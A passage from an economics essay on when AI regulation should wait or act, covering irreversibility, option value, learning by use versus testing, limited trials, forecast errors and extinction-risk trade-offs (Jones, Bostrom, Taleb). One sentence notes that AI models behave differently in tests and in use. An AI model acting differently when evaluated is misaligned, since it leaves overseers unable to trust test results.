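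*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) reports that in Kolstad's work, faster learning favours lower emissions when none of the cost of control is sunk, but can favour either lower or higher emissions when part of it is. Economists who have simulated climate policy disagree about whether irreversible environmental damage or sunk control costs matter more.

In Pindyck's own model, a government chooses when to make a permanent cut in emissions and cannot recover any of the cost. Greater uncertainty always leads to a longer delay, even if the pollution never decays. In one calculation for such pollution, the government should act once 6.74 million tons have built up. If the random changes in the amount of pollution are four times as large, it should wait until there are 16.21 million tons.

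Uncertainty favours delay in this model because adopting the policy commits the government to paying for all the future cuts, while waiting another year adds only one more year of emissions. Pindyck thinks environmental policies often involve such commitments, but concedes that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme.

Some AI harms resemble the pollution in Pindyck's model more than others do. If companies gradually replace junior staff, a year's delay in responding adds roughly a year's harm, and Pindyck's model is a fair guide. But publishing an AI model's weights is a single event, and a government that waits until afterwards can no longer prevent it, so Pindyck's reason for delay doesn't apply.

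Sunk costs are a good reason to prefer precautions that people can drop. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, also from 1996, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. The OECD describes a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa that suggests the public also values flexibility. Respondents were willing to pay for cleaner water, but they required compensation for committing immediately instead of first taking a year to learn about its value. That compensation was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average, though the figure is rough because the survey had only 158 respondents.

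### Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm

Cass Sunstein objects to strong precaution but accepts a narrower principle based on the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm, and don't know how likely or how large it is, should be willing to pay extra to keep the option of preventing it later. This payment resembles the price of a financial option. The most they should pay depends on what they expect to learn and what they would lose by acting too late.

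The principle needs a definition of irreversible harm. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction, and distinguishes two more useful meanings. The first is the loss of flexibility, which the two-period example measures. The second is the loss of something that nothing else can replace, such as a species. Someone might care about the second kind of loss even if there were nothing left to learn.

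Sunstein also recognises that both acting and holding back usually involve irreversible losses. Money spent on reducing one danger cannot be spent on another. A ban on AI cancer screening, for example, could prevent some permanent harms and cause others. Showing that a harm is irreversible is therefore not enough to justify precaution. We also need to compare the size and likelihood of the permanent losses from acting with those from holding back.

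### Should AI laws wait?

Opponents of early AI legislation use the same theory to argue for delay. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option, because they can use their authority now or wait until they know more, and that any decision about a new law should take the value of that flexibility into account.

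The two-period example shows when this argument works. Suppose the step is a new AI law that does some good immediately but could prove either very useful or very damaging. With the same numbers as before, legislators should wait if they could never repeal the law. If they could repeal it and repair its effects for less than 7.5, they should pass it now. Rinehart gives no evidence of how hard AI laws are to repeal.

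He also does not consider that deployment may be irreversible. In the example, holding back was worth 6 because nothing in the first period limited the government's choices in the second. If developers publish the weights of a dangerous model while legislators wait, a later law cannot recover them, so the legislators keep their authority but have fewer options for using it.

Rinehart could reply that waiting does not leave the public unprotected. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and mentions consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. This is a strong reply for harms that these measures can address. If a hiring tool discriminates, for example, a court can order the employer to stop using it and compensate the applicants. But most of these measures work after something has gone wrong, and a recall cannot retrieve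 model weights that thousands of people have already copied.

Either a law or a deployment can be the harder one to undo. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or withdraw access within hours, although it cannot reverse what people have already done with the model. The model becomes harder to withdraw as businesses reorganise around it and lose the staff who knew how to do the work without it.

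Laws also differ in how easily they can be reversed. If legislators repeal a reporting requirement, little is wasted except the paperwork companies have already done. A licensing system is harder to remove, because companies will have spent heavily on meeting its conditions and those with licences may lobby to keep it as a barrier to competitors.

Rinehart's argument is most convincing for a chatbot on a company's servers, where a detailed and permanent law could well be harder to undo than the deployment. It is least convincing for publishing weights, where a temporary restriction would be much easier to reverse than the release. But the restriction has to be temporary in practice. If the step in the example is publishing the weights, allowing it is the better choice when there is more than a 30 per cent chance that legislators would keep a ban after learning that publication was safe.

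An expiry date on the ban would help, because legislators would have to vote to keep it rather than to end it. It would also help if they decided in advance what evidence would lead them to lift it.

Rinehart's reasoning also supports some early laws. A requirement to report serious incidents would commit a government to very little and would provide some of the information that Rinehart wants legislators to wait for. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". If so, a government needs a way to detect these risks before it decides to wait, and it must still be able to act on what it finds.

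## Must society be exposed to a harm to learn about it?

Some harms appear only once people use a technology, while others show up first in a laboratory. The two-period example in the previous section left out this difference. If a government can learn about a harm only from people using the technology, it learns nothing by holding back, and the quasi-option value of holding back is zero.

Learning by use means finding out whether a technology is harmful only by deploying it, while learning by testing means finding out through research or trials, without wide deployment. Economists have built three models of AI regulation that make different assumptions about learning and reach different conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI.

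### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. They call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, and their examples include disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. After a disaster, sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its productivity, and some of them cannot switch back.

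Society learns simply because time passes, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. If a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to arrive in any year, so each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. In the main numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, expect it to take 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8 per cent.

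A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, as in the example, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > *µλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. The probability that a disaster is coming is *µ*, the rate at which it would arrive is *λ*, and the probability that the sector could not switch back is *η*. Damage is *d* times the new technology's output, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. The expression in square brackets is the loss if the sector cannot switch back, which is all the output the old technology would have produced plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

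Sectors with the least potential damage should therefore switch first, and others should follow as *µ* falls. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In this model, faster improvement in a technology can lead society to adopt it later, because the damage grows along with the technology and getting stuck with it becomes far worse. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent annually has a present value of about 71. If the loss grows by 3.8 per cent, its present value is 500.

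By contrast, a sector that delays loses only the extra output it would have had in the meantime. When growth is fast, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, and a short delay hardly affects it.

In the numerical example, half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The formula implies that after 30 years about 29 per cent of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology, compared with 14 per cent for the faster-growing one. For roughly the first two decades, more sectors should be using the faster-growing technology because it overtakes the old technology sooner, but very few should be using either.

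These results hold only if the damage is large. If the new technology's output would still exceed the damage it caused, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, so 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not recommendations.

The most important assumption here is that learning doesn't depend on adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. They accept that early adoption might help people learn and might also add to the risk.

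### Learning only by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that a government can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. The government chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods, from none (0) to full adoption (1). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. If AI is harmful, which has probability *µ*, full adoption also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Partial adoption scales both down. If AI is harmful, the chance that the government discovers this by the end of the first period equals the level of adoption, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

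If the government can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is always a reason to adopt more in the first period. The government gets any benefits earlier, and if there is harm, it finds out sooner and can then stop.

When adoption is irreversible, doubling first-period adoption doubles both the chance of discovering a harm and the amount of harm that nobody can then undo, so the expected loss from discovering the harm too late is four times as large. A government that expects AI to do more good than harm should adopt less at first than it would if it had no prospect of learning. One that expects slightly more harm than good may still want some early adoption, in case it is wrong.

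Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as automation, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He accepts that testing in advance works for medicines and building materials, where laboratory conditions resemble those outside. It works less well when the effects of AI depend on how people adapt to it. In schools, for example, AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them personal tuition. A short trial could show the discouragement but end before the tuition had helped them. A social media algorithm might also seem harmless in a short trial, and cause harm only once millions of people had changed their behaviour in response.

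### One rule, opposite advice

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the probability of harm is 0.3, and the government values the second period 0.9 times as much as the first. The government always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible and the government can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. Full adoption in the first period is worth 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2. By the second period the government knows whether AI is harmful. If AI is harmless, which has probability 0.7, the government continues and gains 1. Otherwise it stops and gets nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, and adopting is worth +0.43 in total. A government that holds back learns nothing, still expects a loss from adopting in the second period, and ends up with 0, so it would do better to adopt in the first period.

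Adopting is better if *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), where *δ* is the discount factor. In the example, *δ* is 0.9 and the limit is 0.388. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator instead of the plus, which would raise the limit to 0.61 and favor adoption in cases where it loses on average. His general conclusion doesn't depend on the slip, and Gans (2025) repeats it in the published article.

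Now suppose that the government can never reduce adoption. If it adopts a fraction *x* in the first period, and expands to full adoption in the second unless it discovers harm, the total value is:

−0.18 + 0.61*x* − 0.81*x*²

This is at most −0.065, when *x* is about 0.38. If *x* is below about 0.22, a lack of bad news isn't reassuring enough to justify expanding, and the value is −0.38*x*. Every positive level of adoption therefore has negative value, so the government should adopt nothing. The manuscript's formula for irreversible adoption also contains slips and incorrectly implies partial adoption here, which would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below about 0.286.

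Finally, suppose that researchers can run a perfect test during the first period without deploying AI. A government that waits for the result loses nothing in the meantime and adopts only if AI is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.63. This is the best choice, because adopting during the test is worth only 0.43 if adoption is reversible and −0.38 if it isn't.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
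|---|---|---|
| Learning only by use | Adopt fully: +0.43 | Adopt nothing: 0 |
| A perfect test without deployment | Wait for the test: +0.63 | Wait for the test: +0.63 |

The rule, the benefit, the damage and the probability of harm are the same throughout the table. A government could therefore release one AI system immediately and hold back another that it considered equally dangerous without applying a double standard, but it would have to show that the two differ in how people can learn about them or in how easily it can withdraw them.

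Real tests are imperfect, and if adoption is reversible, waiting for a test is better than adopting immediately only if the test has at least a 75 per cent chance of revealing a harm that exists. Many AI tests may fall short of that, because models behave differently in tests and in use. If adoption is irreversible, even a test with a 50 per cent chance of finding the harm is worth waiting for.

A government can also change the advice by preparing for the harm. Gans suggests investing in social security, education and cybersecurity to limit the damage if a harm appears. If such measures reduced the damage in the example from 4 to 3, irreversible adoption would be worthwhile even if society could learn about the harm only by using the technology. The best level of adoption would be about 0.59, worth 0.28 before subtracting the cost of the preparations.

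### Limited trials

A government can allow a trial with a limited number of users instead of keeping a technology in the laboratory or releasing it to everyone. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator with this option. The regulator allows full release if an AI system's expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harm to the whole population. Otherwise, it limits the system to a trial, and afterwards either approves it or orders the developer to withdraw it.

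The chance of learning something rises with the number of users, but each extra user adds less than the one before. For example, suppose that the chance rises with the square root of the number of users and that a trial with a million users would be certain to produce useful information. A trial with 10,000 users would then have a 10 per cent chance of doing so, and one with 250,000 users a 50 per cent chance.

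Small trials therefore reveal much more for their size here than in the model by Gans, where exposing 1 per cent of users gives only a 1 per cent chance of discovering a harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that every system that fails the test for immediate release deserves at least a small trial. This result depends partly on their assumption that a trial costs nothing to set up. With a fixed cost, some systems would not be worth trying.

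Without regulation, developers would run trials that are too large, because they ignore most of the harm to other people and tend to be more optimistic than society about the risks. A regulator can prevent this by limiting the number of users, which restricts the size of a trial whatever the developer believes. A tax on harm, which economists often recommend, is less reliable because a developer who thinks a system is safe expects to pay little, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is.

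Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This shows that limited trials of advanced models are feasible, although no regulator required Anthropic to restrict access.

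Trials suit some harms better than others. In the model, the harm done during a trial is proportional to the number of users. This is reasonable for an app that polarises its users' political opinions, but much less so for a system that could help someone build a weapon, since a single user might cause a disaster. A trial among carefully chosen users might also reveal little about misuse, because it would exclude the people most likely to misuse the system.

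A trial is also less useful if nobody can reverse it. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that when release is irreversible, the regulator should skip trials, allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, and forbid all others. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so information that arrives then has no value. Irreversibility doesn't require that assumption. In the worked example above, a government that put the probability of harm at 0.26 should adopt AI partially even if it could never undo that adoption, because it could still decide whether to expand.

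The economists disagree more about the speed of full adoption than about small experiments. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest that adopting a technology in a few sectors first might help people learn about it, though they leave this to future research.

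### Can the response come in time?

In the reversible case, the government discovers any harm at the end of the first period and withdraws AI before the second begins. Real governments take time both to discover a harm and to act on it. Wait-and-see can therefore work only if:

detection time + response time < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Feedback time is the time it takes to detect a harm and respond to it. Suppose that official statistics take two years to reveal a harm and the government takes another three years to respond. If the harm becomes irreversible after six years, a wait-and-see approach can work. If it becomes irreversible after four, the government will learn of the harm two years before the deadline but respond a year too late. Better statistics would solve this problem only if they revealed the harm in less than a year, because the response takes three.

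Even if the condition is met, wait-and-see may still be the wrong policy, because the harm done in the meantime may be too great. If it isn't met, the government has to either act before it has seen the harm or accept that some of the harm will be permanent. The next section covers the extreme case, a harm that ends all learning.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so in practice the decision depends on the probability of meeting the condition. In the worked example where society learns only by using AI, full adoption is better than none if the government has more than a 47 per cent chance of being able to withdraw AI in time. Larger damage would require a higher chance.

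When more people use a technology, its harms usually show up sooner, but people also come to depend on it, and alternatives fall behind. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power. After the Second World War, engineers could have developed either light-water or heavy-water reactors, and heavy-water reactors were probably safer. The light-water design was chosen for submarines, so private companies invested in it for power stations too, and other designs lagged. By the time the Three Mile Island accident raised public concern about safety in the 1970s, switching to another design had become costly. A limited trial avoids some of this dependence, so it can give a government more time to respond.

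### Forecasts of the time available

A government that relies on the timing condition also needs to predict when AI will become capable of causing a harm. If it expects a dangerous capability in 2030 and the capability arrives in 2027, it may not have built the means to detect the harm or respond to it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Members of the public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic about speed, and events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

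| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
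| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Not every forecast was too slow. Todd scored five of his own formal forecasts and found that three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. One of the three, his forecast of AI companies' revenue, may yet prove too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes unusually rapid progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

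The errors in the table are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Anyone who expected it to slow down would have been wrong about several measures at once. He says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for this at the end of 2025, so forecasters may not keep making the same mistake.

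Even so, the size of the errors matters for the timing condition. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97 per cent in 2030, and AI came close to that score more than three years early. If a dangerous capability arrived that much earlier than forecast, the error alone would use up the three years that the government in the example above needs to respond.

Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none so far. The forecasting record is therefore a stronger reason to plan for less time when a harm follows directly from what a model can do than when it also depends on how quickly employers reorganise their work, as job losses do.

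## What changes when the worst outcome allows no recovery?

Ruin is a loss that allows no recovery, so nobody can learn from it and try again. A gambler who loses half of her money can change her strategy and perhaps win it back. If she loses all of it, she can't place another bet, even one that would have won. Extinction would be ruin for humanity. A complete loss of control over AI might be too, even if people survived it, because they could no longer correct what AI systems did. Catastrophic misuse would have to be extreme to qualify, since a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave survivors who could try to prevent another.

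### How small risks add up

Suppose people repeat an activity that has a 1 per cent chance of ruin each time. Their chance of surviving 50 rounds is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, and their chance of surviving 500 rounds is below 1 per cent. If the risk were instead a large but recoverable loss, they could wait for the first loss and then stop. With ruin, they have to stop before it happens because they can't recover afterwards.

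In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. Their conclusion holds only if the risk recurs at a similar size. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every round, the total chance of ruin would never exceed about 2 per cent. For AI, much therefore depends on whether each generation of models brings a fresh risk or developers make them safer as they go.

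Surviving so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose people think that an activity is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1 per cent chance of ruin per round. After 50 rounds without ruin, they should still think there is a 38 per cent chance that it is dangerous. It would take almost 300 such rounds in total to bring this down to 5 per cent. Taleb and his colleagues make the same point about Russian roulette, where one player's survival does not show that the game is safe.

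Ruin also changes the timing condition from the previous section. A government that waits until the harm occurs has no time left to respond, so it can learn only from tests or earlier warning signs. A later section discusses whether a loss of control would give such signs.

### A separate rule for ruin

Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle only when a harm could spread through a whole system and destroy it irreversibly. In those cases, they would forbid an activity unless its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They argue that permanent harm is infinite, so even a small probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. For all other harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

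They apply this rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but scientists have studied the risks extensively and the damage is local, so a government can weigh the costs and benefits of a small number of reactors. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and nearly everyone eats them, so Taleb and colleagues would restrict them severely. But this is a stronger argument that the effects could spread than that they could be ruinous. A harmful gene in most of the world's maize would be a disaster, but people could grow other crops.

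Job losses from AI could spread through the whole world economy without being ruin, because people could still change course afterwards. Taleb and colleagues would therefore leave them to cost-benefit analysis. They would apply the precautionary principle to a loss of control over AI if it could realistically become global and permanent.

They also prefer removing the source of a threat to adding a new intervention, because an intervention's side effects may spread too. By this reasoning, holding back a dangerous AI system would be better than deploying it with a second AI system to police it.

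### Sunstein's principle and maximin

Cass Sunstein, whose principle for irreversible harm appeared earlier, has a separate one for catastrophes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 million deaths may sound negligible, but it amounts to an expected loss of 100,000 lives.
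- Politicians may delay without good reason when they have to pay for precautions now and the benefits will arrive in the distant future.
- People sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, so they have no reliable probabilities to multiply by the losses.

The first two reasons for precaution apply even to someone who only wants to maximise expected value, because they describe mistakes in pursuing that aim. The third applies when there are no probabilities, so nobody can calculate an expected value and people need another rule.

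One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, maximin leads to absurd choices, such as taking a certain gain of 10 over a gamble that pays either 9 or 1,000, however likely the 1,000 is. The philosopher John Rawls therefore defended it only for special circumstances, and in 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into conditions for a precautionary principle. The principle applies only when people lack reliable probabilities, at least one option has an intolerable worst outcome, another guarantees an acceptable outcome, and people care relatively little about gaining more than that guaranteed minimum. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic.

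Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that real decisions rarely resemble Rawls's thought experiment, in which he could stipulate one decision-maker and two well-defined options. Climate policy involves many governments, nobody knows in enough detail how to run the world without fossil fuels, and some remedies may themselves carry catastrophic risks. Strict rules in one country may also drive polluting industries to another.

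AI policy has similar problems. If one country paused AI development, other countries might continue under weaker rules, so the pause would not guarantee an acceptable outcome. Many people also care a great deal about what AI could add to their lives, which conflicts with Gardiner's condition about gains. Maximin is more convincing for a narrower choice, such as whether to publish the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, if most of the model's benefits are available without publication.

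### How much extinction risk is worth accepting?

An economist can also treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, and weigh it against the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a fixed annual probability of extinction, and that society decides how long to use it.

Whether society should use AI that could cause extinction depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. In the United States, a typical estimate for a year of life is $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, another year of AI has an expected cost of 6 per cent of a year's consumption but raises consumption by 10 per cent, so society should start using it. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption,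 and society should stop when the ratio reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the expected cost is 12 per cent from the outset, so society shouldn't start. Jones chose both risks only for illustration.

How soon society should stop depends on γ, the coefficient of risk aversion from the section on irreversibility. The higher it is, the more sharply the utility function curves and the less a rich person gains from extra consumption. With an annual risk of 1 per cent:

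| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The case where γ is 2 shows why the change is so large. Utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. People today have a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so they should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it. In the earlier model of a toxic substance, a γ above 1 weakened the case for cutting back while waiting for better science, but here it strengthens the case for restraint. People are risking their lives for extra consumption that they value less and less as they grow richer.

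In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, depending on what AI would achieve if it went well.

| γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
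| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make far more difference than unlimited wealth when γ is 2 or 3. A lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction because both affect how long people live, whereas extra consumption soon adds little value.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer. Few people would accept such a gamble, which is a reason to doubt that the model includes everything they care about.

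Jones notes that the model leaves out spending on safety, which might reduce the risk, so it could be best to delay using AI until the risk has fallen. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people consider extinction worse.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing this risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes. Serious precautions can therefore be justified without assuming infinite losses or a special concern for the distant future.

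### Can tiny probabilities dominate every decision?

If extinction is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. The reasoning also can't rank two options that both have an infinite expected loss. For example, developing AI might cause extinction, but stopping might leave people less able to prevent extinction from some other cause.

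Defenders of precaution usually reply that only realistic threats count. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on this, even though they disagree on other points. Taleb and colleagues similarly treat some risks as having practically no chance of occurring, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. These replies keep far-fetched scenarios from determining policy, but they require a judgement about which threats are realistic.

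Jones avoids the problem because his model treats extinction as a finite loss. With today's ratio of 6, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent rise in consumption of about 24 cents per person a year. That holds only if the benefit lasts as long as humanity would. If developing AI quickly only brought the same benefits a few years sooner, people would be risking a permanent loss for a temporary gain. The acceptable risk would then be much smaller for anyone who cares about later generations.

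### Are probabilities of AI extinction meaningless?

Jones's cut-offs are useful only if people can estimate the actual risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate it well enough to justify restricting AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts. For AI, there are no past extinctions to learn from and no comparable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement.

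Those judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

Track records can't settle whose estimates of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 per cent. With one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it from their forecasts.

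Under Jones's formula, this disagreement can change whether the risk is acceptable. If AI brought 10 per cent growth but did not lengthen lives, the superforecasters' median would be an acceptable risk whether γ was 2 or 3. The AI experts' median would be acceptable only if γ was 2, and 12 per cent would be too high in both cases. If AI also halved the death rate, all these risks would be acceptable. The forecasts predate most of the progress described in the previous section, so the same people might give different figures now.

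Narayanan and Kapoor say that their objection is empirical and that better evidence could in principle overcome it. But uncertainty also weakens their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader of their essay pointed out, people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom, but that political principle doesn't show that the danger is small.

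Taleb and colleagues treat doubt as a reason for caution. If a model of a dangerous system is unreliable, the outcome could be better or worse than predicted. When ruin is possible, good surprises cannot make up for the worst ones. This argument is a sound reply to someone who infers safety from ignorance, but it works only if there is some reason to think ruin is a realistic possibility.

### Delay also costs lives

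In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them.

In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing, and would fall to 33 per cent if people gained only 20 extra years.

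These figures compare launching immediately with never launching, but the practical question is usually how long to wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent today, waiting a year would save lives on average if safety research reduced the risk to below about 9.3 per cent. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research is slow but still productive, because fast research soon makes waiting unnecessary and research that achieves nothing gives no reason to wait. Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

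Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He notes that very long delays can be best for someone who also counts all future generations, since a few decades are short compared with the future that extinction would destroy. Much of his disagreement with Taleb and colleagues comes from this choice of whom to count. They say that individuals die anyway and that precaution should aim to keep humanity going, whereas Bostrom compares extinction with the same people dying from other causes. Neither view justifies ignoring the harm caused by delay, but the more someone values humanity's survival, the longer they should be willing to wait for a given improvement in safety.

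### Precaution against unknown possibilities

The calculations so far have assumed that people know what might go wrong. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that people often don't, and that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make a project look better than it is.

For example, suppose a project has a benefit of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of doing damage. The government believes the damage would be 20, so it expects a net gain of 6 and approves the project. Unknown to the government, there is an even chance that the damage would be 100. The average damage, if it occurs, is therefore 60, so the project has an expected loss of 2.

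A study costing 1 would reveal which kind of damage was possible. The government could then approve the project only in the less dangerous case, for an average gain of 2 after paying for the study. But it can't calculate that gain in advance, because it doesn't know about the larger damage. It can only reason from experience. If similar projects have often turned out worse than expected, it has reason to think this one might too.

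Grant and Quiggin first consider a strong rule that excludes any plan open to unpleasant surprises when a secure alternative exists. This rule would forbid even the study, since the government might pay for it and then have to reject the project. They therefore propose a milder rule that permits such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. When the worst outcome is ruin, the fallback has to work before that outcome occurs. A developer that tests an AI model on its own servers may have such a fallback, because it can decide not to release the model, but it loses this option once it publishes the weights.

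The argument needs evidence that surprises tend to be bad, which may be true of some technologies and false of others. It also needs a secure alternative, and Bostrom would deny that carrying on without advanced AI is secure. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a way to include unforeseen possibilities in a formal calculation. They add a "none of the above" possibility and set limits on how good or bad it could be, though setting the lower limit is the hardest part when ruin is possible.

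### Does the split need a special rule?

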